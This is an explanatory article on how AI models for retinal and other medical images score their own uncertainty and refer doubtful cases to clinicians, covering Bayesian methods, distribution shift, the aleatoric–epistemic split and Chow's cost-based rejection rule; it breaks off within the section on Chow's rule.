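# Referring uncertain cases to experts in AI image diagnosis: Bayesian uncertainty, distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection

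## What referral under uncertainty is, and where it began

Referral under uncertainty divides diagnostic work between a computer model and a clinician. The model produces a diagnosis for every image and a score for how uncertain that diagnosis is. Cases with a high score go to a clinician, and the model's diagnosis stands for the rest. Some researchers call this deferral or abstention. Much of the work on it uses photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because they can show damage caused by diabetes.

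*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) began this line of work, and two of its photographs show how referral works. A neural network read each photograph 100 times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and each reading gave a probability that the eye was diseased. The standard deviation of these probabilities served as the uncertainty score. For one photograph, the probabilities averaged 0.36, below the 0.5 threshold for disease, so the diagnosis was "healthy", with an uncertainty of 0.14. For the other, the average was 0.68, so the diagnosis was "diseased", with an uncertainty of 0.27. If a clinic set its limit on uncertainty at 0.2, it would send out the "healthy" diagnosis without anyone looking at the photograph and refer the other photograph to an ophthalmologist. The rule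 works well here, because the "healthy" diagnosis was correct and the "diseased" one was wrong.

The cut at 0.5 turns a probability into a diagnosis, while the limit on uncertainty determines whether a clinician has to check it. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) write this limit as γ in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. The model's diagnosis is accepted if its uncertainty score is below γ; otherwise, the case is referred to a clinician. Lowering γ raises the referral rate, which is the share of cases referred, and leaves fewer retained cases for the model to decide alone.

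### Diabetic retinopathy and the cut at grade 2

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. It affects about one in three people with diabetes, according to the International Council of Ophthalmology's *ICO Guidelines for Diabetic Eye Care* (2017), and is a leading cause of vision loss among working-age adults. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy and Current Treatment Approaches* estimates that about 103 million adults had the disease in 2020 and projects 160.5 million for 2045. Laser treatment and injections into the eye can prevent much of this vision loss, but even advanced disease may cause no symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular screening. The Council considers having ophthalmologists screen all of them an inefficient use of resources.

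Graders sort the photographs on a five-step international scale. The waiting times below are the Council's recommendations for well-resourced health systems.

| Grade | Name | Signs in the retina | Next examination | Ophthalmologist needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No abnormalities | 1–2 years | No |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels) only | 6–12 months | No |
| 2 | Moderate | Microaneurysms with other signs, such as small haemorrhages or fatty deposits | 3–6 months | Yes |
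| 3 | Severe | Many haemorrhages in every quadrant, or marked changes in the veins or small vessels | Under 3 months | Yes |
| 4 | Proliferative | New abnormal vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel of the eye | Under 1 month | Yes |

Most referral studies reduce the scale to two classes, counting grades 0 and 1 as negative and grades 2 to 4 as positive. This split follows the Council's rule on who needs a specialist, and *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of screening in Liberia, still uses it. Clinicians call disease at grade 2 or above "referable", a term easily confused with referral under uncertainty. A patient with referable disease needs a specialist because of what the photograph shows, whereas referral under uncertainty sends a case to an expert because the model's reading is unreliable. Human screening has long had a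 version of this second rule. Under the Council's guidelines, screeners refer a patient to an ophthalmologist if they cannot examine the retina.

### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration

If 200 of 1,000 photographs show referable disease and a model flags 170 of them, its sensitivity is 85%. If it clears 640 of the other 800, its specificity is 80%, and the remaining 160 are false alarms. Either figure is easy to raise by letting the other fall. A model that flags every photograph, for example, has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. Accuracy, the share of all diagnoses that are correct, is 81% in this example. A model that called everybody healthy would reach 80% without detecting any disease, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when most patients are well.

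Moving the cut on the probability trades sensitivity against specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, summarizes performance over all possible cuts. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two diseased images get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased image has the higher probability in five of the six pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

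Because AUC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. If a model gives 100 images a probability of 0.8 and about 80 of them turn out to be diseased, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are, it is over-confident. Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (2022) that ordinary neural networks tend to be over-confident and can give a diagnosis a high probability even when it is wrong.

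### How the images in use come to differ from the training images

A model is most likely to do well when tested on in-domain data, meaning images from the same source as its training images. In a clinic, the images, the patients or the mix of diseases may differ from those in training, a difference known as distribution shift.

Equipment is the most familiar cause. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a prostate cancer model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine and then used on scans from the 1.5-tesla machines in ordinary hospitals. The same anatomy therefore looks different to the model. The population also shifts, because the research patients are younger than those in the clinic and the prostate changes in size and appearance with age. When both shifts happen at once, a model can learn a false rule, such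 as that image quality predicts cancer.

Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, can change even when the images look just as they did in training. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. With the sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 80% from above, about half of flagged photographs (170 of 330) show disease when prevalence is 20%, but only 8% (17 of 213) do when it is 2%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) simulated such changes in 30 medical image tasks. Calibration generally got worse as the gap in prevalence grew, and decision thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over. Both problems matter for referral, which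 relies on a score and a threshold. If the new prevalence can be estimated, the models can be recalibrated to it, which in this study cut the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%.

The disease may also be more advanced than any in the training set. Band and colleagues tested this case by training models on 33,545 retinal photographs of grades 0 to 2 and evaluating them on 3,524 of grades 3 and 4. Many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of moderate ones, so a good model should still classify these photographs as diseased, but with more uncertainty. But bleeding into the gel of the eye appears only in the later grades.

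Finally, an image may be out-of-distribution, meaning that it is of a kind absent from the model's training data, such as an eye with a tumour or a chest X-ray uploaded by mistake. A network whose only categories are "healthy" and "diseased" will still produce a probability for it.

Different kinds of shift usually occur together. In another test, Band and colleagues apply models trained on photographs from the United States to photographs from India, which are noisier and come from different patients and cameras. A hospital may not notice a shift. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports considerable drops in performance on lower-quality images and on patients with other illnesses, but clinics may not routinely record image quality or those illnesses.

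### Why confident errors are the main danger

Referral catches an error only if the uncertainty score is high. A confident error, meaning a wrong diagnosis with low uncertainty, falls below the referral threshold, so no clinician sees it. In eye screening, such an error can delay follow-up. A patient with proliferative disease should be examined again within a month, but a confident reading of "healthy" would send that patient away for a year or two.

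Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 photographs and the clinic refers the 200 most uncertain to ophthalmologists. If 60 of the errors are among those 200, the model makes 40 errors in the 800 photographs it retains, and its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, about 20 of them are among the referred photographs and the rate stays at about 10%. If only 10 are, the rate on the retained photographs rises to about 11%, and the ophthalmologists have spent their time on 190 photographs that the model had read correctly. The model's overall accuracy is the same in all three scenarios, but referral reduces the error rate only when errors are more common among the most uncertain photographs. A distribution shift can weaken that relationship as well as increase the number of errors.

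### The study by Leibig and colleagues

Leibig and colleagues, at the ZEISS Vision Science Lab and the University of Tübingen, released their study as a preprint in 2016 and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2017. Classifiers that can withhold a prediction already existed, and Jaskari and colleagues describe referral as a type of "reject option" classification. But they credit Leibig's group with introducing the simulated referral process used in later studies of diabetic retinopathy. In this process, researchers rank the test images by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain, and measure performance on the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) uses the same design with a much newer retinal model.

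The group trained its networks on EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs used in a public competition on the website Kaggle. It has 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images, and about 73% of them show no retinopathy. The group also tested the networks on Messidor, a separate set of 1,200 images not used in training. The two tasks were detecting any retinopathy (grade 1 or above) and detecting moderate or worse disease (grade 2 or above).

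For each task, the researchers trained a network with dropout after every convolutional layer. Dropout switches off random units during training. The researchers also left it on when they ran the network on the test images, a method known as MC dropout, which approximates a Bayesian neural network (one with a probability distribution over its weights). Running the network a hundred times on one image took less than 200 milliseconds. They compared it with JFnet, a network that had finished fifth in the competition. JFnet has dropout only near its output and combines the photographs of a patient's two eyes.

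On the task of detecting any retinopathy in the EyePACS test images, referring the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy on the retained images from about 87% to at least 90%. Setting aside a random 20% made no difference. AUC rose in every setting:

| Test images and network | Task | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, new network | Any disease | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
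| EyePACS, new network | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, new network | Any disease | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, new network | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| EyePACS, JFnet | Any disease | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| EyePACS, JFnet | Moderate or worse | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

The gains are steady but modest. On the moderate-or-worse task, JFnet without any referral matched the new network with a fifth of the cases removed, so a stronger network bought as much as 20% referral did. (JFnet had the advantage of seeing both eyes.)

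The most often cited result is that Leibig and colleagues' system exceeded 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the minimum in the National Health Service's diabetic eye screening programme, when it referred between 0% and 20% of cases, depending on the network, the task and the data. On Messidor it needed no referral. The comparison with the NHS standard is loose. The figures come from Taylor and Widdowson's *The management of grading quality* (2015), which uses them to identify human graders who do badly in an online test. The test uses images on which three expert graders agreed, and according to its guidance, a pass does not indicate how well someone grades in daily work. The English grades also don't correspond exactly to the international ones. Cleland's *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (2023) includes a table that lists the English grade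 R2 beside "severe", not "moderate". Where referral was needed, the network met the standard only on the images it retained, after the hardest ones had been referred.

Leibig and colleagues also argued that the Bayesian treatment was necessary. When they ranked images by the ordinary output of a network with dropout turned off, referral helped less, and for detecting any disease it did worse than random selection until about 30% of the images had been referred. Two findings weaken this argument. Leibig and colleagues themselves found JFnet's ordinary output usable as an uncertainty score, and Jaskari and colleagues later got strong uncertainty estimates from a standard network, probably because they had regularised it heavily (trained it in a way that discourages large weights).

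The score picked out cases that a doctor would find difficult. At the highest levels of uncertainty, the referred images came mostly from the grades on either side of the cutoff. At an uncertainty limit of 0.2, patients with one healthy and one diseased eye accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images but about 8% of the retained ones, even though the network processed only one eye at a time.

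The uncertainty score was much less dependable at flagging images that weren't of retinas. The researchers gave the networks 49,101 everyday photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection. Average uncertainty was higher than for retinal images, but the scores overlapped heavily with those of the EyePACS photographs, many of which had high uncertainty for ordinary diagnostic reasons. A separate detector, which measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training set, distinguished the ImageNet pictures from retinal ones much more clearly. Messidor was the study's only test on retinal photographs from another source, and the networks performed better and were less uncertain on it than on EyePACS. The study therefore didn't show how well referral would work under a shift that made the model worse.

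## How a Bayesian network produces an uncertainty score

Leibig and colleagues' 100 readings of each photograph are one version of a Bayesian prediction. An ordinary neural network has a single value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and gives one probability of disease per image. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights, and each set of weights drawn from it gives its own probability of disease. The average of these probabilities determines the diagnosis. The uncertainty score depends on the average, the spread of the individual probabilities around it, or both.

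### From prior to posterior to prediction

Before training, the designer chooses a prior, p(w), which is a distribution over the weights w. A common choice is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero for every weight, so that small weights are more probable than large ones. The training data D enter through the likelihood, p(D | w), which is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct labels of the training images. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after training:

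p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a new image x, the prediction is an average over all possible networks, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the predictive distribution over the diagnosis y. Suppose only two networks are possible and the prior gives them equal probability. If the training labels are twice as probable under Network 1 as under Network 2, the posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If Network 1 gives a new photograph a 0.9 probability of disease and Network 2 gives it 0.3, the predictive probability of disease is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

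A real network has millions of weights, and its output is a non-linear function of them. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that this makes it impossible to compute the posterior exactly. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, draw S sets of weights from it, and average the S predictions. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) do this for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesions in *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems*. The number of samples varies widely between studies. Band and colleagues drew five per model, while Leibig's group drew 100.

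### Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a choice between "healthy" and "diseased", with a probability of disease p, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at ln 2, or about 0.693, when p is 0.5. The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The entropy of the averaged probability is called the predictive entropy, and it measures total uncertainty.

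Total uncertainty mixes two things. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates them with a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% but have little data to go on. Doubt about the rain itself, when its chance is known, is aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt about the estimate is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. For a Bayesian network, the standard formula is

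predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The aleatoric part is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual samples. The rest of the predictive entropy is the mutual information. It measures how much knowing the right weights would reveal about the diagnosis, and it is zero when all the samples agree. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this split in 2018.

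Two images show what the split adds. Both have an averaged probability of 0.5.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Five sampled probabilities of disease | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Entropy of each sample (nats) | 0.693 for all five | 0.199, 0.325, 0.693, 0.325, 0.199 |
| Predictive entropy (total) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 0.693 | 0.348 |
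| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 | 0.345 |

A clinic that refers by predictive entropy will refer both images, since both have the highest possible score. The reasons for the uncertainty should differ, though. All five networks give even odds for Image A, perhaps because it is blurred or shows disease on the border between grades 1 and 2. If so, more training data wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, and an ophthalmologist might not be able to resolve it from the same photograph either. The clinic would do better to take another photograph or examine the patient. Four of the five networks make clear predictions for Image B, but those predictions conflict. The photograph may show something rare in the training set that an ophthalmologist would recognise at once.

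de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, recommend the same two responses: a new picture when the uncertainty is aleatoric, a human reader when it is epistemic. But they also note that people often have information the model lacks. A clinician who knows the patient's history may be able to resolve Image A after all.

Band and colleagues rank cases by total uncertainty, reasoning that either part can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Leibig's group used the standard deviation of the samples, which measures only how much they disagree. This standard deviation is 0 for Image A and about 0.38 for Image B. With the limit of 0.2 from the earlier example, the clinic would refer Image B but let the model decide Image A, even though Image A's probability is exactly at the cutoff between "healthy" and "diseased".

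### How each method gets its samples

The usual baseline is a single network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a Gaussian prior, this training aims to find the weights at the peak of the posterior, so the result is called a maximum a posteriori (MAP) network. It gives one probability per image, whose entropy can serve as an uncertainty score, but there are no other sampled networks whose predictions can be compared with it. If a clinic had only the network that gave Image B a probability of 0.95, the entropy would be 0.199 and the photograph would probably never reach a clinician.

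The other methods need more training, storage or computing time to produce their extra samples. The table compares these requirements for five samples per image, partly using estimates from Abboud, Lombaert and Kadoury's *Variational Visible Layers*.

| Method | Networks trained | Numbers stored, relative to one network | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1× | 1 pass |
| Mean-field and radial variational inference | 1 | 2× | 5 passes |
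| Rank-1 variational inference | 1 | Slightly over 1× | 5 passes |
| Function-space variational inference | 1 | Up to 2×, depending on how many layers are random | Up to 5 passes |
| MC dropout | 1 | 1× | 5 passes |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5× | 5 passes |
| SWAG | 1 | 2× or more | 5 passes |
| Bayesian last layer | 1 | Slightly over 1× | 1 pass, plus 4 more through the last layer |

#### Variational inference

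Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into an optimisation problem. The designer picks a family of simple distributions, and training looks for the member q(w) that comes closest to the posterior. In practice, training maximises

E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term rewards weights that fit the training labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution q is from the prior and penalises larger differences.

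In the mean-field version, every weight has its own independent Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To draw a sample, the computer takes a random number ε for each weight from a standard Gaussian and sets the weight to μ + σε. The independence makes the method computationally practical, but it is also the method's main flaw. In a true posterior, many weights vary together because a change in one can compensate for a change in another, and a mean-field distribution can't represent this. Abboud and colleagues also list noisy training, longer training times and difficulty with large datasets among its drawbacks.

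Radial variational inference changes how the samples are drawn. In a layer with 10,000 weights, the vector of random numbers ε has a length of about 100, so nearly every mean-field sample lies far from the centre of the distribution, which makes the training signal noisy. The radial version divides ε by its length, keeping only the direction, and multiplies the result by a single random number that is typically around 1. Samples therefore fall much closer to the centre. The method still learns only one mean and one standard deviation per weight, and does not learn how particular weights vary together.

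The rank-1 version makes far fewer numbers random. Each layer has a matrix of fixed weights, and the method multiplies its rows and columns by random factors. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but needs only 2,000 random factors. However, the weights can't vary independently, because each factor changes a whole row or column at once.

Function-space variational inference starts from a different complaint. It is hard to say what a sensible prior over millions of weights would be, but easier to say how the network's predictions should behave, for example that they should be uncertain far from the training data. Rudner and colleagues therefore compare distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The exact comparison would involve every possible set of inputs. They make it manageable with two approximations:

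- They treat the network as linear near its average weights. With Gaussian weights, the outputs are then Gaussian too, and the divergence has a formula.
- They measure the divergence on randomly drawn sets of "context" images at each training step and use the largest value.

The linear approximation gets worse as the weights vary more. The choice of context images also matters, because training can enforce the prior only on those images. Band and colleagues used a version with a random final layer in their retinal benchmark.

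#### MC dropout

Training with dropout and weight decay is roughly equivalent to variational inference with a family of distributions in which each unit is either on or off. This is the easiest method to add, because a clinic with a network trained this way can get samples by leaving dropout on during prediction, as Leibig's group did.

MC dropout's distribution over the weights is crude, however, because the designer fixes the dropout rate in advance and training can't learn a separate spread for each weight. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which the uncertainty from MC dropout was much the same everywhere, even for inputs far from the training data. De Jong and colleagues say the dropout rate also affects how well the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty separate, and they tune it for that purpose.

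#### Deep ensembles and SWAG

A deep ensemble consists of several ordinary networks trained separately from different random starting points. The networks tend to end up with quite different weights, and their predictions are the samples. Ensembles in medical imaging commonly have five networks. Training five networks takes more computation than training one, and five is still a very small sample of all the networks that fit the data. The networks also share the same training images and design, so they can make the same mistake with the same confidence. A shallow ensemble reduces the computation by giving one shared network several output layers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) includes shallow ensembles among the 19 methods it tests.

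SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) gets its samples from a single training run. It saves the weights at intervals near the end and fits a Gaussian to these snapshots. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) used 30 snapshots from the last 30 passes through the training data. Unlike mean-field inference, full SWAG captures some of the ways weights vary together, though a diagonal version that needs less computation does not. Because all the snapshots come from one run, they cover only one region of good solutions. Christensen and colleagues suggest that this lack of diversity explains why SWAG and dropout did worse than ensembles in their tests.

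#### Last-layer methods and SNGP

Most of a network turns an image into features, and the last layer turns the features into a diagnosis. Last-layer methods treat only the last layer's weights as random, so the computer can calculate the features once and then sample the last layer many times with almost no extra computation. The last-layer Laplace approximation, for example, takes a trained network and fits a Gaussian around its last-layer weights. The less a change in the weights affects the fit to the training data, the wider the Gaussian is in that direction.

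These methods fail if the features have already lost the relevant information. A network trained only to separate healthy from diseased retinas may give a strange image nearly the same features as an ordinary one, so no last layer can tell the two apart. This problem is known as feature collapse.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) is meant to prevent this. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows as an image's features get further from those of the training images. Spectral normalization limits how strongly each layer can transform its input, which helps keep different images from ending up with the same features.

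There is some evidence that spectral normalization improves estimates of epistemic uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 datasets with real inputs but simulated outcomes, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty. SNGP's epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the correct values, compared with 0.38 for a similar method without spectral normalization. Adding spectral normalization to four other methods that rely on one network's features raised their correlations by 0.10 to 0.11, but it made no difference to ensembles or MC dropout. The tests used small numerical prediction tasks without images, so they support the idea behind SNGP more than its use in a clinic.

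All these methods vary the network, but another method, test-time augmentation, varies the image, for example by rotating it slightly before each reading.

### Whether ensembles count as Bayesian

Researchers don't all use the word "Bayesian" in the same way. Band and colleagues distinguish deep ensembles from Bayesian neural networks because an ensemble doesn't explicitly infer a distribution over the weights of a single network. de Jong and colleagues list ensembles, along with MC dropout, as approximations to a Bayesian network.

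Band and colleagues are right that an ensemble is not Bayesian in the strict sense. Bayes' theorem would weight each member by its posterior probability, whereas an ensemble gives equal weight to networks trained from different random starting points. In a looser sense an ensemble is Bayesian, because it averages over several networks that all fit the data, as the predictive distribution requires. Training each member with weight decay is also an attempt to find a peak of the posterior. The distinction doesn't affect referral, since the formulas for predictive entropy and mutual information are the same whether the five probabilities come from an ensemble or from variational inference.

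### Can the two parts be separated in practice?

The interpretation of Images A and B assumes that expected entropy measures ambiguity in the image and that mutual information measures uncertainty in the model. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions both measures and the practice of adding them together.

Part of the problem is that with two diagnoses, the total uncertainty can't exceed 0.693 nats, so the epistemic part must approach zero as the aleatoric part approaches that limit. If all five networks gave a chest X-ray a 0.5 probability of retinopathy, the X-ray would get the same scores as Image A, and the clinic couldn't tell from them that the model was unable to judge this kind of image.

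Mutual information also gives an oddly low score for complete ignorance, if this is represented by sampled probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The score is then only 0.193 nats, less than for Image B. It reaches its maximum of 0.693 when half the samples are exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1. Because of such faults, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a split based on variance instead. The aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the samples, and the epistemic part is the variance of p. For Image A this gives 0.25 and 0, and for Image B 0.105 and 0.145. Image B's uncertainty is now mostly epistemic, whereas the entropy formula divided it about equally.

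#### Evidence from everyday images

The practical case against the split comes largely from Mucsányi and colleagues. On ImageNet, they calculated both parts with 12 methods and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between them, so an image that scored high on one part nearly always scored high on the other. They estimate that a correlation of at most 0.45 would arise naturally, because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data.

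de Jong and colleagues reply that correlation isn't a failure in itself. If hard images tend to be both ambiguous and unfamiliar, two accurate estimates should rise and fall together. They propose a more direct test, which changes one cause of uncertainty at a time. Training on more images should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one alone. Replacing some training labels with random ones should do the reverse.

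Each estimate generally responded to the cause it was meant to measure, but also to the other estimate's cause. The best case was an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic estimate hardly reacted to wrong labels (a correlation of 0.015), but its aleatoric estimate still changed with the size of the training set (0.947). An ensemble whose members all started from the same pretrained network did much worse. Its epistemic estimates were tiny, and both estimates correlated at 0.9 or more with the wrong cause. The same problem may affect medical imaging, where developers often start from a pretrained network because they have few labelled images.

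#### Evidence from medical images

Christensen and colleagues tested 19 combinations of methods in models that outline structures in lung CT scans, MRI scans of throat tumours and photographs of the optic nerve. In every model with an explicit epistemic component, the epistemic part was on average less than a fifth of the aleatoric part, so the total was mostly aleatoric. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it didn't help.

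Even so, the split was often useful. For most combinations, the epistemic part was better at detecting altered or unfamiliar scans, while the aleatoric part better matched disagreement between human experts. Ensembles of ordinary networks did best overall.

Toure and Stephens (2026) ran the most relevant test for referral in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs from three collections, trained a fully Bayesian network with a form of variational inference, and compared ways of choosing which cases to refer. Their main measure was the share of retained photographs with moderate or worse retinopathy that the model misread as mild or healthy. When they referred 20% of cases, this share was 40% with predictive entropy as the score. It was lower with mutual information, which measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty, but still 34%.

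They improved the results further by measuring how much the networks' predictions differed for each diagnosis. Their score splits the mutual information among the diagnoses, and each diagnosis's share is approximately the variance of its sampled probabilities divided by twice their mean. Ranking cases by the larger of the two values for the serious grades lowered the miss rate to 30%. But when they switched to MC dropout, the score's advantage over mutual information across the full range of referral rates nearly disappeared, so the sampling method mattered at least as much as the formula.

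Across the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues compared, rank correlations with the correct epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Most methods came closer to measuring the spread of plausible answers than the expected error of the model's own prediction, which points to a limit that no formula can remove. If the model is too simple, for instance, its samples may all agree on a wrong answer, and mutual information will be low despite the error. Distribution shift can cause confident errors in other ways.

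#### What to do without a clean split

One response is to build the separation into the network. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each part its own parameters and training target. The epistemic output is trained to predict the model's errors, and the aleatoric output is trained to predict how ambiguous the labels are. The aleatoric estimates follow disagreement between annotators, but the method needs information about label ambiguity, which many medical datasets lack because only one person graded each image.

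Another response is to stop insisting on the two categories. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they combine several distinct ideas, and starts instead from the decision to be made and the consequences of getting it wrong. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper about language-model agents, likewise advise choosing whichever score works best for the task, such as abstaining, regardless of its label.

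That advice is sound for a referral system. Predictive entropy is a reasonable default because it doesn't depend on the split being accurate, and mutual information is worth using if it catches more errors on the clinic's own validation images. Using the split to choose between a new photograph and a human reader depends much more on its accuracy. de Jong and colleagues warn that the separate estimates aren't ready for high-stakes decisions without thorough testing in the setting where people will use them.

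### Making only part of the network random

Much recent work tries to reduce the computing resources that Bayesian methods need by making only some weights random. Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, trace this interest to a 2023 proof by Sharma and colleagues that, in principle, a network needs only as many random parameters as it has outputs, provided that they are in the early layers and the rest of the network is flexible enough. The proof shows what such a network could represent, but not whether training will find that representation or which parameters to make random.

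According to *Utilising Gradient-Based Proposals Within Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025), partly random networks can outperform fully random ones, and making the first layer random has worked best. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025), which deals with chemistry and materials, starts with an ordinary trained network. It selects a few layers, centres their priors on the trained weights and freezes everything else.

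Linhard and Filippone's method automatically selects which parameters stay random. Before training on the labels, it adjusts the standard deviation of each parameter's prior, pushing as many of these standard deviations as possible towards zero. Parameters whose standard deviations fall below a cutoff stop being random, but training can still change their values, so the network doesn't lose any capacity. On standard tabular datasets, a network with about half of its parameters made non-random in this way performed as well as a fully random one. In a simulated task with two likely outcomes, picking the random parameters by chance gave results up to a hundred times worse.

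Abboud and colleagues tested the idea on medical images, with mean-field inference in the first layer, the last layer or both. They used skin photographs and chest X-rays for diagnosis, and skin photographs and lung scans for outlining lesions. The methods hardly differed in diagnostic accuracy, but they did differ in how well predictive entropy picked out the errors. On the chest X-rays, the largest of the four datasets, the best options included freezing a trained network and making only its last layer, or only its first and last layers, random.

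On the skin-lesion outlines, the fully variational network, in which every layer is random, was the best at flagging its own failures. However, its outlines overlapped with the correct ones by only 0.76, compared with about 0.84 for the other methods. Abboud and colleagues recommend making only the first and last layers of a trained network random, or just the last layer if speed matters.

This seems to conflict with another result from Toure and Stephens. They added wrong labels to a set of everyday images and compared a fully Bayesian network with a frozen, pretrained network that had a Bayesian last layer. Wrong labels should raise only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. For a 1% rise in the aleatoric part, the epistemic part changed by less than 0.05% in the fully Bayesian network and by between 0.7% and 2% in the frozen one. But Abboud and colleagues measured something different.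 They tested whether total uncertainty can flag errors, which it may do even when its two parts can't be separated. A clinic that only needs to rank cases for referral can therefore consider converting a pretrained network, which takes less computation. A clinic that wants to know why a case is uncertain has more reason to train the whole network as a Bayesian one.

The choice of layers may also affect how well the model complements its human readers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Classification*, Kampen, Reimann and colleagues (2026) found in two medical tasks that the choice of random parameters affected how well the model's uncertainty matched human uncertainty. They choose these parameters to improve the final decision that the model and human make together, so the best choice for one group of clinicians may not be the best for another.

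## Turning a score into a referral decision, and measuring the result

An uncertainty score ranks cases, but the cutoff for referral depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how much time clinicians have. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied the same problem in machines that read printed characters and could reject uncertain ones, and derived the best rule for rejecting them.

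### Chow's rule

Suppose a missed disease costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, a referral costs 0.5 and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected costs are:

- 20p for the diagnosis "healthy", which is wrong with probability p
- 1 − p for the diagnosis "diseased", which is wrong with probability 1 − p
- 0.5 for a referral

Referral is the best option when both diagnoses have an expected loss above 0.5. The expected loss of a "healthy" diagnosis is above 0.5 when the probability of disease, p, is greater than 0.025, and that of a "diseased" diagnosis is above 0.5 when p is less than 0.5. The model should therefore refer patients with p between 0.025 and 0.5, diagnose those below this range as healthy and diagnose those above it as diseased.

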